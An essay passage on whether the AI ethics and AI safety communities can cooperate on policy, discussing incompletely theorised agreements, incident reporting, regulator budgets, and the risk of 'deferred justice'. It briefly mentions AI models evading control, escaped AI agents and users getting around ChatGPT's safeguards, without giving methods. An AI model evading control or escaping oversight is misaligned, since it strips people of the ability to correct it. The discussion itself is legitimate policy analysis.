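People can support the same law for different reasons. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose that researchers with near-term concerns and those with long-term concerns work together on AI policy on this basis. They borrow the term "incompletely theorised agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who used it to explain how judges with rival theories can still agree on how to decide a case.

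Two people can support the same incident-reporting law for different reasons. One wants reports because they reveal which groups a lending program harms, and the other because they may give warning of a model that evades control. They don't have to agree on how likely an AI takeover is or how much weight future generations deserve. The camps have argued about these questions for years, so waiting for full agreement could mean waiting indefinitely.

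Stix and Maas admit that such agreements can be brittle, may be only stopgaps, and may rest on vague principles. Europe's reporting rules illustrate the last problem. Everyone can support reporting "serious incidents", but the agreement achieves little if a company can argue that a cyberattack doesn't count. Parties can support a rule for different reasons, but they need to agree on its definitions.

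The disagreement also returns when a regulator has to divide its budget. Suppose a new office receives 500 reports a month and can investigate only 50. It should start with the lenders and employers that affect the most applicants if its purpose is to protect people from discrimination, but with escaped AI agents, even if nobody has been hurt, if its purpose is to prevent a catastrophe. The legislature never chose between these purposes, so the director has to, perhaps under pressure from whichever camp has better connections. Reserving a fixed share of investigations for each kind of report would prevent this, but the camps would have to negotiate the shares before the law passed.

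### An alliance against accelerationists

In the 2026 version of the essay on AI ethics and AI safety, Häggström argues that the perceived conflict between the two communities rests mostly on misunderstandings. Häggström wants them to go beyond agreeing on single measures and join forces against people who want to accelerate AI.

Part of the argument is about whether total attention is fixed. Suppose ethics and safety each get 50 units of attention. If the total stays the same and safety's portion rises to 70, ethics falls to 30. But if interest in safety raises the total to 150 and ethics gets 40% of that, ethics has 60 units despite its smaller share. Häggström treats which of these happens as an empirical question and considers the evidence so far inconclusive.

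The essay also points to a technical problem that both camps share. Within two weeks of ChatGPT's release in 2022, users had found ways around the safeguards meant to stop it from explaining how to make methamphetamine or producing racist slurs. The blogger Scott Alexander concluded that AI companies did not know how to control their models, and that neither camp would get what it wanted until they did. This argument applies well to harms that come from failed safeguards, but less well to harms from a landlord's screening program that does exactly what the landlord wants.

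Transformer makes the practical case for an alliance between the two communities. Members of both supported the EU AI Act and President Biden's executive order. The article also reports that a technology trade association appeared to have led a successful campaign against an AI bill in Connecticut. Against that kind of opposition, two groups that each have a few sympathetic legislators may together win a vote that neither could win alone.

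But some of the distrust is about power. Häggström concedes some support for Émile Torres's view that parts of the safety community are too close to the accelerationists, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic profess concern about safety while racing to develop AI. Häggström suggests that safety advocates talk less about future generations and more about the danger to people alive now. That might make their reasons more persuasive, but it wouldn't reassure someone whose main objection is that these companies make decisions for everyone else. Such a critic would want safety advocates to support measures the companies dislike, such as inspectors with the power to stop a release.

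The weaker side of an alliance might also have to wait. Roytburg and Miller call postponing equity until speculative future risks have been dealt with "deferred justice". This could happen without anyone intending it. A joint bill might begin with duties on both hiring software and frontier models, lose the hiring duties in the final negotiations, and pass with a promise to return to them next year. Job applicants would then have helped to pass a law that did nothing for them. The same could happen to frontier rules in a legislature that cared mainly about child safety.

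Personal ties offer little protection against such a breakdown, because few people connect the two fields. In Roytburg and Miller's network of research papers, 5% accounted for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within one field rose from 83% to almost 91%. Political campaigns may have wider networks than researchers, but an alliance that depends on a few people could end when they change jobs.

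Written terms would be safer, and in them each camp could promise to oppose a joint bill if negotiators removed the other's main protections. Both could also insist on separate minimum budgets. A strong federal frontier AI bill that overrode state rules on hiring software would test the promise, because the catastrophic-risk camp would have to oppose a law it badly wanted.
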